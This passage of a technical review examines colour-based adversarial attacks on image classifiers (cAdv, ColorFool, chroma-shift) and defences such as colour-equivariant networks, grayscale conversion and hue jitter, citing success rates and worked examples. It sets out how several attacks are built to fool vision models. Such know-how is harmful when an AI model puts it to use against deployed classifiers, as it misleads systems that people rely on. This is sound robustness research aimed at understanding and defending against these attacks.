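CIFAR-10 gives a more realistic comparison. Under hue shifts, the ordinary network of Lengyel and colleagues averaged 85.26% accuracy and the two-stage hybrid averaged 91.43%, so the hybrid makes about 40% fewer errors on a random shift. That average is very weak evidence of how the hybrid would do against 1,000 guesses. A single random hue shift did about as much damage to the ordinary VGG16 of 2018 as to Lengyel and colleagues' ordinary network, but up to 1,000 guesses cut the VGG16's accuracy to 5.7%.

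High accuracy on hue-shifted images also does not guarantee that a network trained with jitter will withstand an attack. With jitter, the ordinary CIFAR-10 network scored 93.03% on the original images and 92.91% on shifted ones, but the VGG16 trained on colour-shifted images in 2018 still lost nearly a quarter of its correct answers under attack.

Searches of the literature up to October 2026 found no test of a colour-equivariant network against an optimised recolouring attack, though one may exist. Sun lists CEConv and the two designs from Yang and colleagues as the colour-specific networks in this line of work. The experiments that accompanied those three networks used random or fixed colour changes and did not search for the most harmful one.

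The simplest version of the missing worst-case test would run the network on each picture at all 360 whole-degree hue shifts and count the picture as correct only if every label is right. This needs no new attack, because a single hue shift is just one number. Researchers could get a first estimate from the existing hue tests by counting the results this way instead of averaging them.

An attacker can also use gradients to search for a hue shift, as *Efficient Search of Comprehensively Robust Neural Architectures via Multi-fidelity Evaluation* (Sun, Yao and colleagues, 2023) describes for ordinary networks. Like PGD, this search takes repeated small steps in the direction that raises the network's error, but it adjusts the hue shift instead of the pixel values. If the network's accuracy peaks at several hue angles, the search can stop in a shallow dip and miss a deeper one, so trying every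 angle is safer for a single hue shift. Gradients are more useful for ReColorAdv, which has thousands of numbers to adjust. ReColorAdv would also be a tougher test, because no single hue rotation matches its changes.

### Indirect evidence from rotated images

The closest available evidence comes from networks equivariant to rotating the image rather than its hue. In *Robustness of Rotation-Equivariant Networks to Adversarial Perturbations*, Dumont, Maggio and Montalvo (2018) compared an ordinary ResNet-44 with a version equivariant to quarter-turns and mirror images. They rotated CIFAR-10 images by up to 10 degrees and shifted them by up to 3 pixels in each direction. These rotations fall between two angles the equivariant network covers, 0 and 90 degrees, much as yellow falls between red and green.

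The table shows the average share of attacks that fooled each network, counting only images that the network normally labels correctly. Local distortion is a white-box attack that bends small parts of the image.

| Change to the image | Ordinary | Equivariant |
|---|---|---|
| Rotation | 77.9% | 52.1% |
| Movement | 88.8% | 66.5% |
| Rotation and movement | 88.4% | 70.1% |
| Local distortion | 83.4% | 83.1% |

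Equivariance appeared to help even between the covered angles, though rotation still fooled the equivariant network about half the time. But the ordinary network's figures are suspiciously high. Convolution is already equivariant to position, so moving an image by at most 3 pixels shouldn't fool a network 89% of the time.

The results for birds suggest another explanation. Bird was the only class in which at least 80% of the attacks failed on every picture. Dumont and colleagues inferred that the network had learned nearly invariant features for birds. A network that classified almost any altered picture as a bird would produce the same pattern, and attacks would then succeed on most pictures from the other nine classes, or about 90% of the total. A mistake in preparing the altered images could cause such misclassification, so the size of the improvement on CIFAR-10 is doubtful.

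The improvements elsewhere were small. On handwritten digits, rotation attacks succeeded 1.2% of the time against an ordinary network and 0.9% against the quarter-turn design. On ImageNet, a different rotation-equivariant design lowered the rate from 6.5% to 5.4%. Harmonic Networks, which are equivariant to every angle, did worse than the ordinary network on digits, at 4.8%. Covering every angle therefore doesn't guarantee robustness in practice, and covering every hue may not either.

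Dumont and colleagues also tried two attacks that change individual pixels, FGSM and DeepFool, which fooled the networks completely in almost every case. By contrast, Wang, Uddin and colleagues (2025) reported in *Bridging Symmetry and Robustness* that networks combining ordinary layers with layers equivariant to rotation and scale resisted FGSM and PGD better than standard networks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, without adversarial training. Both findings can be true, since an attack strong enough to defeat every network hides any difference in their robustness.

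Wang and colleagues also offer a theory of why equivariance should help. It uses an estimate of how far an image can change before the label does:

safe distance = (score of the predicted class − score of a rival class) / (steepest slope of that difference nearby)

The estimate for the image is the smallest value over all rival classes. If the lead is 3 and can shrink by at most 2 per unit of change, the image is safe up to a distance of 1.5. Wang and colleagues prove that the steepness is the same for an image and its transformed copies if the transformations preserve distances.

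A pooled CEConv network with three hues meets this condition, because rotating the hue by 120 degrees only swaps the colour channels. A red car and its exact green copy therefore have the same safe distance. The theorem doesn't guarantee that this distance is large, so small changes may fool the network equally easily on both cars.

A second theorem concerns an image's "orbit", the set of all its transformed copies. Wang and colleagues argue that an equivariant network's gradients change much less along the orbit than away from it, so the network suppresses changes along the orbit but stays exposed to others. For transformations that vary smoothly, the orbit is a curve, and an image can move along it in small steps. With three hues, the orbit consists of three separate images. A hue shift of 5 or 60 degrees leads away from all three, so the theorem does not show that the network is protected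 at the angles an attacker would choose.

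## What if the colour change differs from place to place in the image?

The hue tests on photographs rotated every pixel's hue by the same angle. Some attacks instead vary the colour change by location. Unlike ReColorAdv, they can recolour a road without changing the colour of a car that matches it.

### cAdv: steering a colourisation network

A colourisation network adds plausible colours to a black-and-white picture. The one Bhattad and colleagues used for cAdv takes the CIELAB lightness L of each pixel, a set of colour hints, and a mask that marks where the hints apply. If a user hinted that one spot on an umbrella is red, the network would spread red over the umbrella and stop at its edge. In cAdv, an optimiser supplies the hints instead of a user.

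The attack starts by choosing regions that should roughly keep their colours. It sorts the pixels into eight groups of similar colour and checks how certain the colourisation network is about each group. The network is fairly certain about roads, which are usually grey, but not about umbrellas, which come in many colours. The attack picks 50 spots in the k groups with the most certain colours and uses the true colours of those spots as its first hints. It then adjusts the hints H and the mask M by gradient steps to minimise

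loss(classifier(colouriser(L, H, M)), chosen wrong label)

It stops when the classifier gives the chosen label and its confidence has settled.

With k = 4, the attack produced the chosen label for 99.78% of ImageNet photographs from ten classes on ResNet50, 99.83% on DenseNet121 and 100% on VGG19. Bhattad and colleagues also tested Hosseini and Poovendran's hue-and-saturation attack with chosen labels, and it succeeded on 1.2% of images. That attack relies on two random numbers, which seldom produce a particular error even though they often produce some error.

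Using more groups for the hints makes the pictures look more natural but weakens the attack. With one group (k = 1), 52% of the images still fooled ResNet50 after JPEG compression, and people asked to pick the real picture from a pair chose the altered one 43% of the time. With eight groups (k = 8), the figures were 38% and 48%.

Bhattad and colleagues also tried changing the colourisation network's own weights, without any hints. The resulting colours looked unrealistic but often matched the target label. To get a car classified as a tench, a freshwater fish, the attack coloured the grey road blue, which a hue shift can't do because grey has no hue.

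### ColorFool: recolouring by region

*ColorFool* needs only the classifier's predicted labels. A segmentation network first divides the picture into regions such as wall, person and sky. The attack then adds an offset to the two colour coordinates of CIELAB, a (green to red) and b (blue to yellow), and leaves L alone. The permitted offsets depend on the region:

- people keep their colours
- plants stay between green and yellow
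- sky and water stay between green and blue
- everything else can take any offset

For each trial, the attack draws new random offsets and multiplies them by n/N, where n is the trial number and N is the maximum number of trials, so the first changes are small. The attack stops at the first wrong label.

As printed, the formula gives all the regions in the last group the same offset. A photograph of a kitchen without people or plants would then get the same colour shift throughout, so the attack varies less by location than its description suggests.

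The table compares attack success rates on 3,000 ImageNet photographs. The hue-and-saturation attack is a reimplementation of the 2018 one. The last column shows ColorFool without its natural-colour restrictions.

| Network | Hue and saturation | ColorFool | ColorFool, any colours |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 88.9% | 91.7% | 94.8% |
| ResNet18 | 93.1% | 93.4% | 95.4% |
| AlexNet | 99.4% | 99.5% | 99.8% |

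Choosing colours by region made little difference on ImageNet, because a uniform shift already fooled these networks on most images. The difference was larger on CIFAR-10, where the attack's success rate against ResNet50 rose from 86.3% to 97.5%. On photographs of private places such as bedrooms, ColorFool fooled a ResNet50 95.9% of the time.

Training against additive noise did not help against ColorFool. On CIFAR-10, combining such training with a loss that pushes the classes apart reduced an additive attack's success rate on a ResNet110 from 96.9% to 50.0%, but ColorFool still succeeded on 99.9% of images.

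*Natural Color Fool* (2022) replaces ColorFool's hand-picked list of sensitive regions with a library of realistic colours for each kind of region, and refines the result using the gradients of a substitute network. It was still a standard colour attack in 2025. *NatADiff* (2025), which proposes an attack based on image generators, reports that *Natural Color Fool* fooled the network it was designed against on 51% to 75% of images. The same images fooled other networks 12% to 37% of the time, and *NatADiff* attributes this lower rate to the fact that the attack can change only colour.

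Fazlija and colleagues included cAdv and Natural Color Fool among the six attacks they ran on their adversarially trained ResNet-50. Of the 17,796 attempts, 6,924 (39%) succeeded. They could not establish for any of the six attacks that people's ratings of the altered images were within 0.2 points of those for real photographs on a five-point scale. Viewers in Bhattad and colleagues' study had found cAdv's images harder to spot, but they saw each pair for only three seconds.

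### Moving the colours but not the brightness

The attack in *Imperceptible Adversarial Examples by Spatial Chroma-Shift* invents no new colours. It slides the existing ones a short distance across the picture. The program converts the image to YUV, where Y is luma and U and V hold the chroma. For each pixel (i, j), it picks a displacement (Δi, Δj) and sets

- new Y at (i, j) = old Y at (i, j)
- new U and V at (i, j) = old U and V at (i + Δi, j + Δj)

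The displaced point usually falls between pixels, so the program averages the four nearest pixels, giving closer ones more weight. Every step has a gradient, so a white-box attacker can adjust all the displacements to make the classifier fail. A stricter version keeps each displacement under one pixel in each direction.

Shifting the chroma changes nothing inside an area of one colour. The effect appears at edges, where the red of a car might spill half a pixel onto the road while the brightness outline does not move. In a study with ten photographs and 77 people, participants judged the stricter version's picture to be the same as the original in 78% of cases, compared with 87% for pairs that were identical.

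The free version fooled a ResNet50 on 98.1% of CIFAR-10 images and an Inception-v3 on 96.1% of photographs from a 2017 attack competition. With displacements under a pixel, the rates were 88.8% and 86.8%. (The tables describe the competition attack as aiming for a chosen label and the CIFAR-10 attack as accepting any error. The text has them the other way round.)

These rates exclude pictures with too little colour for the attack to exploit, which removed 1,467 of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images. If the attack failed on all of them, its success rate over the whole set would be 83.7%, still very high for a change that does not alter luma. Three adversarially trained ResNet50s offered only partial protection, and the free version of the attack fooled them on 67% to 95% of images.

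### What grayscale conversion removes

Grayscale conversion works on one pixel at a time, so it removes any change that preserves luma, even if the attacker has given each pixel a different hue.

The chroma-shift attack comes closest to preserving luma exactly, and the study behind it acknowledges that converting images to grayscale could serve as a defence. Conversion lowered accuracy on untouched images from 93.7% to 86.3% on CIFAR-10 and from 92.6% to 79.5% on the competition photographs. The networks had apparently learned only from colour images, so retraining them on grayscale should recover much of the lost accuracy. The study did not measure how often the attack succeeds after conversion.

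Clipping could let some of the attack survive conversion to grayscale. Suppose a white pixel takes on the chroma of a neighbouring red pixel, (200, 50, 50). Keeping its luma at 255 would require (360, 210, 210), which an 8-bit image can't store. Clipping red to 255 lowers the luma to about 224, and the change appears in the grayscale copy as a faint line along the edge.

ColorFool and cAdv change the grayscale copy more, because they preserve CIELAB lightness rather than luma. Pure red has a lightness of 53, the same as a grey of 127, but its luma is 76. Turning that grey into pure red would therefore leave lightness unchanged but darken the grayscale copy by 51 levels.

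ColorFool's large offsets can also produce colours outside the range a pixel can store. If the attack adds 100 to the a coordinate of a nearly white wall with a lightness of 95, clipping gives a strong pink, roughly (255, 139, 245). The wall's luma falls from about 241 to 186, and even its lightness falls to 74.

No single brightness channel exactly blocks ColorFool, cAdv and the chroma-shift attack. A defender could keep L instead of luma, which would remove the changes from ColorFool and cAdv except those caused by clipping. But part of the chroma-shift attack would get through, because colours with the same luma can differ in lightness. For example, pure red and a grey of 76 have the same luma, but their lightness is 53 and 32 respectively.

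Neither the ColorFool paper nor the cAdv paper reports results against a grayscale network. Bhattad and colleagues noticed that cAdv tends to produce blobs that differ from their surroundings in colour but not in brightness. They suggest that such blobs are rare in the images classifiers are trained on, because colour and brightness usually change together in natural photographs. If the attack depends on these blobs, converting the image to grayscale should weaken it considerably, at least until the attacker reruns it with the conversion included.

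The chroma-shift study already proposes getting round the defence by allowing small changes in Y or combining the attack with additive noise. Judging by the luma-only noise of Pestana and colleagues, the changes in Y might not need to be large.

### Why one correction cannot undo several tints

Suppose an attacker takes a uniformly grey picture, (100, 100, 100), and multiplies red by 1.4 in the left half and by 0.6 in the right. The left half becomes reddish and the right half greenish blue. The mean of each channel is still 100, so gray-world correction leaves both tints in place. A better estimate of the light wouldn't help, because the left half needs its red divided by 1.4 and the right half by 0.6.

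A more flexible formula has a similar limit if it depends only on a pixel's colour. When an attacker paints an orange car the exact blue of the sky behind it, the formula has to return the same colour for both, so it can't restore the car's orange without also turning the sky orange.

The defender could apply gray-world correction to each region separately, but any region that contains only a lemon would then lose its yellow, just as a close-up of a lemon does. With small enough regions, this converts the whole picture to grayscale, which is simpler to do directly.

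CIConv does not need to estimate an overall tint, but it responds to colour edges. If cAdv put a blob of colour on a plain wall without changing the brightness, the blob's outline would appear in CIConv's edge map, while a luma-only copy of the image would show little or nothing there.

### Equivariant features across a boundary

A colour-equivariant network handles local hue shifts well as long as each filter lies inside one region. The proof for CEConv's first layer shows why. Let m(y) be the number of hue steps by which the attacker turns the pixel at position y. The output at position x and hue k is then

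Σ_y f(y) · H(k − m(y))ψ(y − x)

If m(y) has the same value m at every pixel under the filter, this equals the original output at hue k − m. The responses on the car shift by one hue position and those on the road by two, but they are otherwise unchanged.

If the filter covers a boundary, m(y) has two values, and the output mixes parts that belong to different hues. For example, a two-pixel filter that detects red (200, 50, 50) on the left and green (50, 200, 50) on the right has the weights (1, −½, −½) in its left half and (−½, 1, −½) in its right half. The table shows the responses of its three hue copies.

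| Pixels | Copy at 0° | Copy at 120° | Copy at 240° |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red beside green | 300 | −150 | −150 |
| Both turned by 120° (green beside blue) | −150 | 300 | −150 |
| Only the left turned (green beside green) | 75 | 75 | −150 |

When the hue of both pixels rotates, the response of 300 moves to the next copy of the filter, and pooling recovers it. When only the left pixel's hue rotates, the largest response falls to 75. The network is equivariant to changes that preserve the hue difference between neighbouring regions, and a local shift changes that difference.

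Deeper layers make this worse, because their filters combine features from places further apart. Suppose a red door and a red bumper each give the responses 9, 1, 1, and a later filter adds them hue by hue to get 18, 2, 2. If the attacker turns only the bumper green, its responses become 1, 9, 1 and the sums become 10, 10, 2. The largest sum drops from 18 to 10, although the network still detects each part as strongly as before.

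Pooling over hue before this later layer prevents the drop. The door and the bumper then each contribute their largest response, 9, and the sum is 18 whatever their colours. But the later layer can no longer detect whether the door and the bumper match in colour. The hybrid CEConv networks pool this way after one or two stages, so local shifts should affect them less than they affect a network that pools at the end. Lengyel and colleagues tested them only on shifts of the whole picture.

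Even with early pooling, after just two equivariant stages, many features near the edge of an object would mix its hue shift with that of the background. In a standard ResNet-18 with an input 224 pixels wide, a feature depends on a patch 43 pixels wide after the first stage and 99 pixels wide after the second.

The published attacks don't rotate hues. ColorFool adds an offset to the a and b channels, which can make even a grey wall pink. The chroma-shift attack alters the pixels along edges, where even the first layer's filters receive a mixture. Hue equivariance therefore gives no guarantee against any of the three attacks, even within a single region.

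### The 3D Shapes test

Yang and colleagues tested local hue changes directly in their 2024 study, using 3D Shapes, a set of computer-drawn scenes in which a single object stands on a floor in front of a wall. The object, floor and wall each have one of ten colours. The training images used only the first five, chosen separately for each part of the scene. In the global test, all three parts took colours from the other five. In the local test, only the object did, while the wall and floor kept colours from the training images.

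The table gives the error rates, with the spread across three training runs in brackets. Hue-3 and Hue-4 are the HSL designs with three and four hues.

| Network | Familiar colours | Global change | Local change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.00% (0.00) | 51.25% (9.59) | 26.66% (19.60) |
| Hue-3 | 0.00% (0.00) | 0.03% (0.04) | 0.04% (0.03) |
| Hue-4 | 0.00% (0.00) | 0.00% (0.00) | 0.00% (0.00) |
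| CEConv, three hues | 0.00% (0.00) | 0.02% (0.03) | 0.05% (0.04) |
| CEConv, four hues | 0.00% (0.03) | 0.60% (0.25) | 0.53% (0.43) |

The ordinary network's average of 26.66% is a rough figure, since the spread across runs is nearly three-quarters as large. Some runs must have done far better than others on the new object colours. The equivariant networks did well in every run.

Hue-4's perfect score on the global test may be partly due to the choice of colours. If the ten colours are evenly spaced around the hue circle, each unfamiliar colour is directly opposite a familiar one. One of Hue-4's copies shifts the picture's hues by 180 degrees, which would change every test image into a combination of colours from the training set.

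That explanation fails for the local test, which makes the local result more impressive. Rotating the picture's hues by 180 degrees gives the object a familiar colour but the wall and floor unfamiliar ones, so no copy matches the training images. The network also pools only in its last layer, where mismatched hues should do the most harm. It probably succeeded because the training images combined the colours of object, wall and floor freely. Filters that relied on a particular pairing would have been little use, so training would have favoured filters that used outlines and shading instead.

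Photographs don't train a network in this way. Bananas are usually yellow and often lie beside other fruit, so a network can learn to rely on combinations of colours, which an attacker can then change. The 3D scenes are also very easy to classify (the ordinary network's error on familiar colours is 0.00%), so the classifier can lose a lot of evidence at the boundaries and still get the answer right.

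The local test contains only 125 combinations of colours (five for each surface), and Hue-4 made at most one error on 36,000 test images over the three runs, so an attacker limited to those combinations would achieve almost nothing. But cAdv can choose from a continuous range of colours, vary them within a single surface, and use the classifier's gradient to search for the most damaging ones. Yang and colleagues did not run such an attack. Running cAdv against Hue-4 and against a version that pools early, both trained on photographs, would show how much of the protection remains.

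## Can ignoring colour create errors of its own?

Grayscale conversion and pooling over hue guarantee that certain colour changes leave a classifier's label unchanged, even when it should change. If someone recolours a photograph of a ripe tomato so that it shows an unripe one, a classifier that ignores the change will keep the old label, which is now wrong.

Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018), in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, call such an image an invariance-based adversarial example. They write D for the classifier and o for an "oracle", which can stand for the label a person would give. The altered image x* then satisfies

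D(x*) = D(x), but o(x*) ≠ o(x)

In a recolouring attack, by contrast, only the classifier's label changes. Jacobsen and colleagues point out that the same picture can be either kind of error, depending on which picture the attacker started with. Suppose a classifier labels a green tomato "ripe". The classifier was too sensitive to the edit if the attacker started with a green tomato that it had labelled correctly, but not sensitive enough if the attacker started with a red one.

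### How much a trained network ignores

To find out what a network ignores, Jacobsen and colleagues built one that they could run backwards. It turns an image into an equally long list of numbers and loses nothing on the way. For ImageNet, 1,000 of these numbers are the class scores, and the rest play no part in the label. They took the scores from one photograph and the remaining numbers from another, and ran the network in reverse:

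x* = F⁻¹(scores of image 1, remaining numbers of image 2)

The result looked like image 2, but the network gave it exactly the same 1,000 scores as image 1. The network was about as accurate as a ResNet18, with a top-1 error of 29.50% compared with 30.43%. A gradient search produced similar pictures for an ordinary ResNet152, though the scores matched only approximately.

Jacobsen and colleagues blame the usual training objective, which rewards correct labels but does not encourage a network to learn more clues once a few are enough. They tested this by adding a single pixel to each training image of a handwritten digit, with the pixel's position indicating the class. A ResNet classified every image correctly when the pixel was present but misclassified 73.80% when it was removed.

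Colour can play the same role as that pixel. A network that has learned to recognise lemons by their yellow colour may make little use of their shape, and training it without colour would force it to use shape. Removing colour can therefore correct an excess invariance to shape while creating an excess invariance to colour.

As a remedy, Jacobsen and colleagues propose a second classifier that tries to predict the label from the numbers the first one ignores. The main network is trained to make this second classifier fail, which pushes information about the class into the scores. On the single-pixel test, the invertible network's error fell from 57.09% to 34.73%. But neither this nor any other training method can recover the colour information that grayscale conversion deletes before the first layer.

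### Why no single limit works

Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, show that protection against one kind of error can cause the other. For an image x, let ε*(x) be the size of the smallest change that makes people give it a different label. Common measures of size match human judgement poorly, so some larger changes leave people's label as it was. A defender who trains a classifier to ignore every change up to a limit ε then has two options:

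- If ε is below ε*(x), the classifier may still make mistakes on larger changes that don't matter to people.
- If ε is above ε*(x), the classifier ignores a change that it should have noticed.

A measure of the size of a change that matched human judgement perfectly would solve the problem. Tramèr and colleagues prove that finding one is as hard as solving the classification task, because anyone who had it could give a new picture the label of the nearest labelled one.

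The researchers tested the argument on MNIST, a collection of small grayscale digits, because it was the only dataset on which networks of the time could resist large changes. For each digit, a program looked for the most similar digit of another class, allowing for small rotations and shifts, and used it to alter the original within a fixed limit. One of the researchers also altered 50 digits by hand. Forty people then labelled the results, and an alteration counted as successful if at least 70% of them agreed on the same new label. When each pixel's value could change by up to 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1, 37% of the automatic alterations and 88% of the manual ones succeeded.

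Tramèr and colleagues then ran these images through a network whose designers had proved that it would label at least 87% of test images correctly after any change of up to 0.4 per pixel.

| Images | Network agrees with the original label | Network agrees with people |
|---|---|---|
| 100 altered by the program | 96% | 63% |
| 50 altered by hand | not reported | 12% |

The proof was correct, but the limit was so wide that it included changes that turn one digit into another. Narrower limits also did some harm. A network trained to resist changes of 0.2 did worse on the altered images than a network with no defence.

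The ordinary MNIST test images don't reveal this problem, because few or none of them are so close to another class. CIFAR-10 has the same weakness as a test of colour defences, because none of its classes differ only in colour.

### Two tomatoes with the same luma

The colours in this example are invented for illustration. Suppose a classifier has to sort tomatoes into ripe and unripe. The ripe ones are red, (200, 50, 40), and the unripe ones are green, (58, 120, 52). Their lumas are

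- ripe: 0.299 × 200 + 0.587 × 50 + 0.114 × 40 = 93.71
- unripe: 0.299 × 58 + 0.587 × 120 + 0.114 × 52 = 93.71

Shading multiplies all three channels by roughly the same factor, so the lumas also match on the darker side of the fruit. A photograph of the red tomato and a copy recoloured green can therefore have the same grayscale version, apart from rounding. A classifier that receives only luma must give both the same label, so it will mislabel one of them. A larger network or more training data would not fix this. Using CIELUV lightness instead of luma would hardly help with this pair, because both colours have a lightness of about 45.

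A robustness test could miss the error. If the tester recolours ripe tomatoes and keeps "ripe" as the correct answer, a classifier that always answers "ripe" scores 100%.

Real ripe and unripe tomatoes often differ in brightness, size or gloss as well as colour, so a grayscale classifier may do better than this in ordinary use. But a dishonest seller might be able to fool it without editing any photographs, by picking green tomatoes of the right brightness.

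A colour-equivariant network can avoid the error if it keeps its hue copies separate. The table shows the responses of the filter (1, −½, −½) and its two copies, as in a CEConv layer with three hues. The last row is a brighter green, made by rotating the hue of the ripe tomato by 120 degrees.

| Colour | Luma | Red copy | Green copy | Blue copy | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ripe (200, 50, 40) | 94 | 155 | −70 | −85 | 155 |
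| Unripe, same luma (58, 120, 52) | 94 | −28 | 65 | −37 | 65 |
| Unripe, hue rotated (40, 200, 50) | 135 | −85 | 155 | −70 | 155 |

The red copy responds most strongly to the ripe tomato and the green copy to both unripe ones, so later layers can tell ripe from unripe. Pooling keeps only the last column. The pooled network might still recognise the duller green tomato by its weaker response, but the brighter green one gives the same result as the red one.

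Adding more filters doesn't help, because a hue rotation makes the copies of every filter change places in the same way. If the tomato lies on a grey background, which the rotation leaves unchanged, the pooled features of the whole picture are the same for a red tomato as for a bright green one. Pooling over more hues creates more such pairs. A grayscale classifier could tell this pair apart by brightness, so the two defences fail on different colours.

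Keeping the hue copies lets an attacker influence the label through hue again. One compromise would be to use pooled features to identify the object as a tomato and unpooled features to judge whether it is ripe. A hue shift could then change "ripe" to "unripe", which is also how a person would judge the recoloured tomato, but it would be less likely to make the network mistake the tomato for a different object.

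### Did people's labels change?

Testing a colour defence properly requires two labels for each altered image, one from the network and one from people, which gives four possible outcomes.

| | Network keeps the original label | Network changes its label |
|---|---|---|
| People keep the original label | Correct | Successful recolouring attack |
| People change their label | Error from excess invariance | Correct if the network's new label matches people's |

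Most tests assume that people always keep the original label, so these tests count everything in the bottom row as if it belonged in the top row.

SCOOTER, by Fazlija and colleagues, is the most careful study of how people judge recoloured images, but its results can't be used to fill in this table because participants rated only how genuine each image looked.

The online study had 346 participants and covered six attacks, three of which change colours. Participants first had to pass a colour-blindness test and pick out the modified picture in at least five of six pairs. Each then rated 50 untouched ImageNet photographs and 50 images altered by a single attack, from −2 (definitely modified) to +2 (definitely real). Six further images served as attention checks.

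| Attack | Participants | Success against the network | Mean rating, altered images | Mean rating, real photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hue and saturation (2018) | 74 | 14.2% | −1.06 | 0.92 |
| cAdv | 61 | 30.8% | −1.67 | 0.92 |
| Natural Color Fool | 61 | 92.2% | −1.69 | 1.03 |

People clearly noticed all three attacks. But the instructions told them to rate any image with unusual colours as modified, and gave grayscale pictures as an example. A participant who saw a purple horse should have chosen "definitely modified" even if they had no doubt it was a horse.

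People can recognise an object in an image that they think is fake. *Fine-grained Synthesis of Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (2019), a study of computer-generated pictures, reports that the majority of three viewers chose the correct label for 99.2% of the adversarial images, while viewers judged only 71% to 74% of them to be real. In *Assessing Robustness via Score-Based Adversarial Image Generation* (2023), 60 people labelled images based on CIFAR-10, and their majority vote was correct for 94% of the altered photographs. Neither attack was a recolouring attack, so the percentages may differ for recoloured images.

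Fazlija and colleagues provide some indirect evidence on labels. They showed the successful adversarial images to four other networks, which had classified about 99% of the original photographs correctly. These networks still correctly classified 93% to 96% of the images from the hue-and-saturation attack, 75% to 88% of those from cAdv and 66% to 92% of those from Natural Color Fool. Most of the images apparently still contained plenty of evidence for the original class.

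Networks are an imperfect substitute for people, though, because they may ignore a change that people would notice. *A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (Borji, 2026) gives an extreme case, an attack that makes a large change to an image while keeping the network's label the same. On CIFAR-10, the target network remained 100% accurate and almost completely confident on pictures that had become coloured noise. A second network recognised only 48.5% of them, and a pilot with five people also found a gap. Warning systems based on the target network's confidence detected none of the images.

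The second network's failures suggest that an independent network is a better check than the target. But that check would be unreliable if both networks ignored the same colours.

### What this means for published success rates

If people keep the original label for a share q of the images that fool a network, then

true success rate = published success rate × q

The published rate is correct only if q is 1, so it is an upper limit. If q were 90% for Natural Color Fool, its success rate in the SCOOTER study would fall from 92.2% to 83.0%. It would fall to cAdv's published rate only if people changed their label for two-thirds of Natural Color Fool's successful images, which seems unlikely given how well the other networks did.

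ImageNet has a class for Granny Smith apples, which are green. If an attack turns one red, the network may well be right to stop classifying it as a Granny Smith. Correcting for such cases probably makes little difference for CIFAR-10, whose classes are animals and vehicles, and a larger difference for food.

Published robust accuracy can also be too high. When an attack turns a Granny Smith apple red, a network that ignores colour gets credit for still answering "Granny Smith", even though that variety is green. This could inflate the results of a defence that removes colour on the classes where colour matters most.

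### How wide a range of hues to cover

A defence should cover hue shifts up to the point where people would change the label, which depends on the class. For a truck, the range is the whole colour circle. The red tomato in the example has a hue of about 4 degrees and the green one of equal luma about 115 degrees, so the limit for "ripe" lies between them. If that limit is a shift of 40 degrees, a defence that covers the whole circle will classify green tomatoes as ripe, while one that covers only 40 degrees will leave trucks unprotected against larger shifts.

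Colour jitter can use a different range of hue shifts for each class, because the correct labels are available during training. Grayscale conversion and pooling act before the network has classified the object, so they can't vary the range by class. With jitter, the training program could shift the hue of trucks by any angle but limit ripe tomatoes to 40 degrees, since shifting them around the whole hue circle would train the network to label green tomatoes as ripe. Class-specific jitter still gives no guarantee against an attacker who searches for the worst shift.

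To find the limits, researchers would have to show people objects at different hue shifts and ask what they see. The 70% agreement rule of Tramèr and colleagues would give a clear cut-off. Two features of Borji's published test page would also be useful: viewers can answer "cannot tell", and nobody sees the same picture at two strengths. The second feature matters especially for hue, because someone who has already seen the tomato in red may remember it as ripe when it appears in green.
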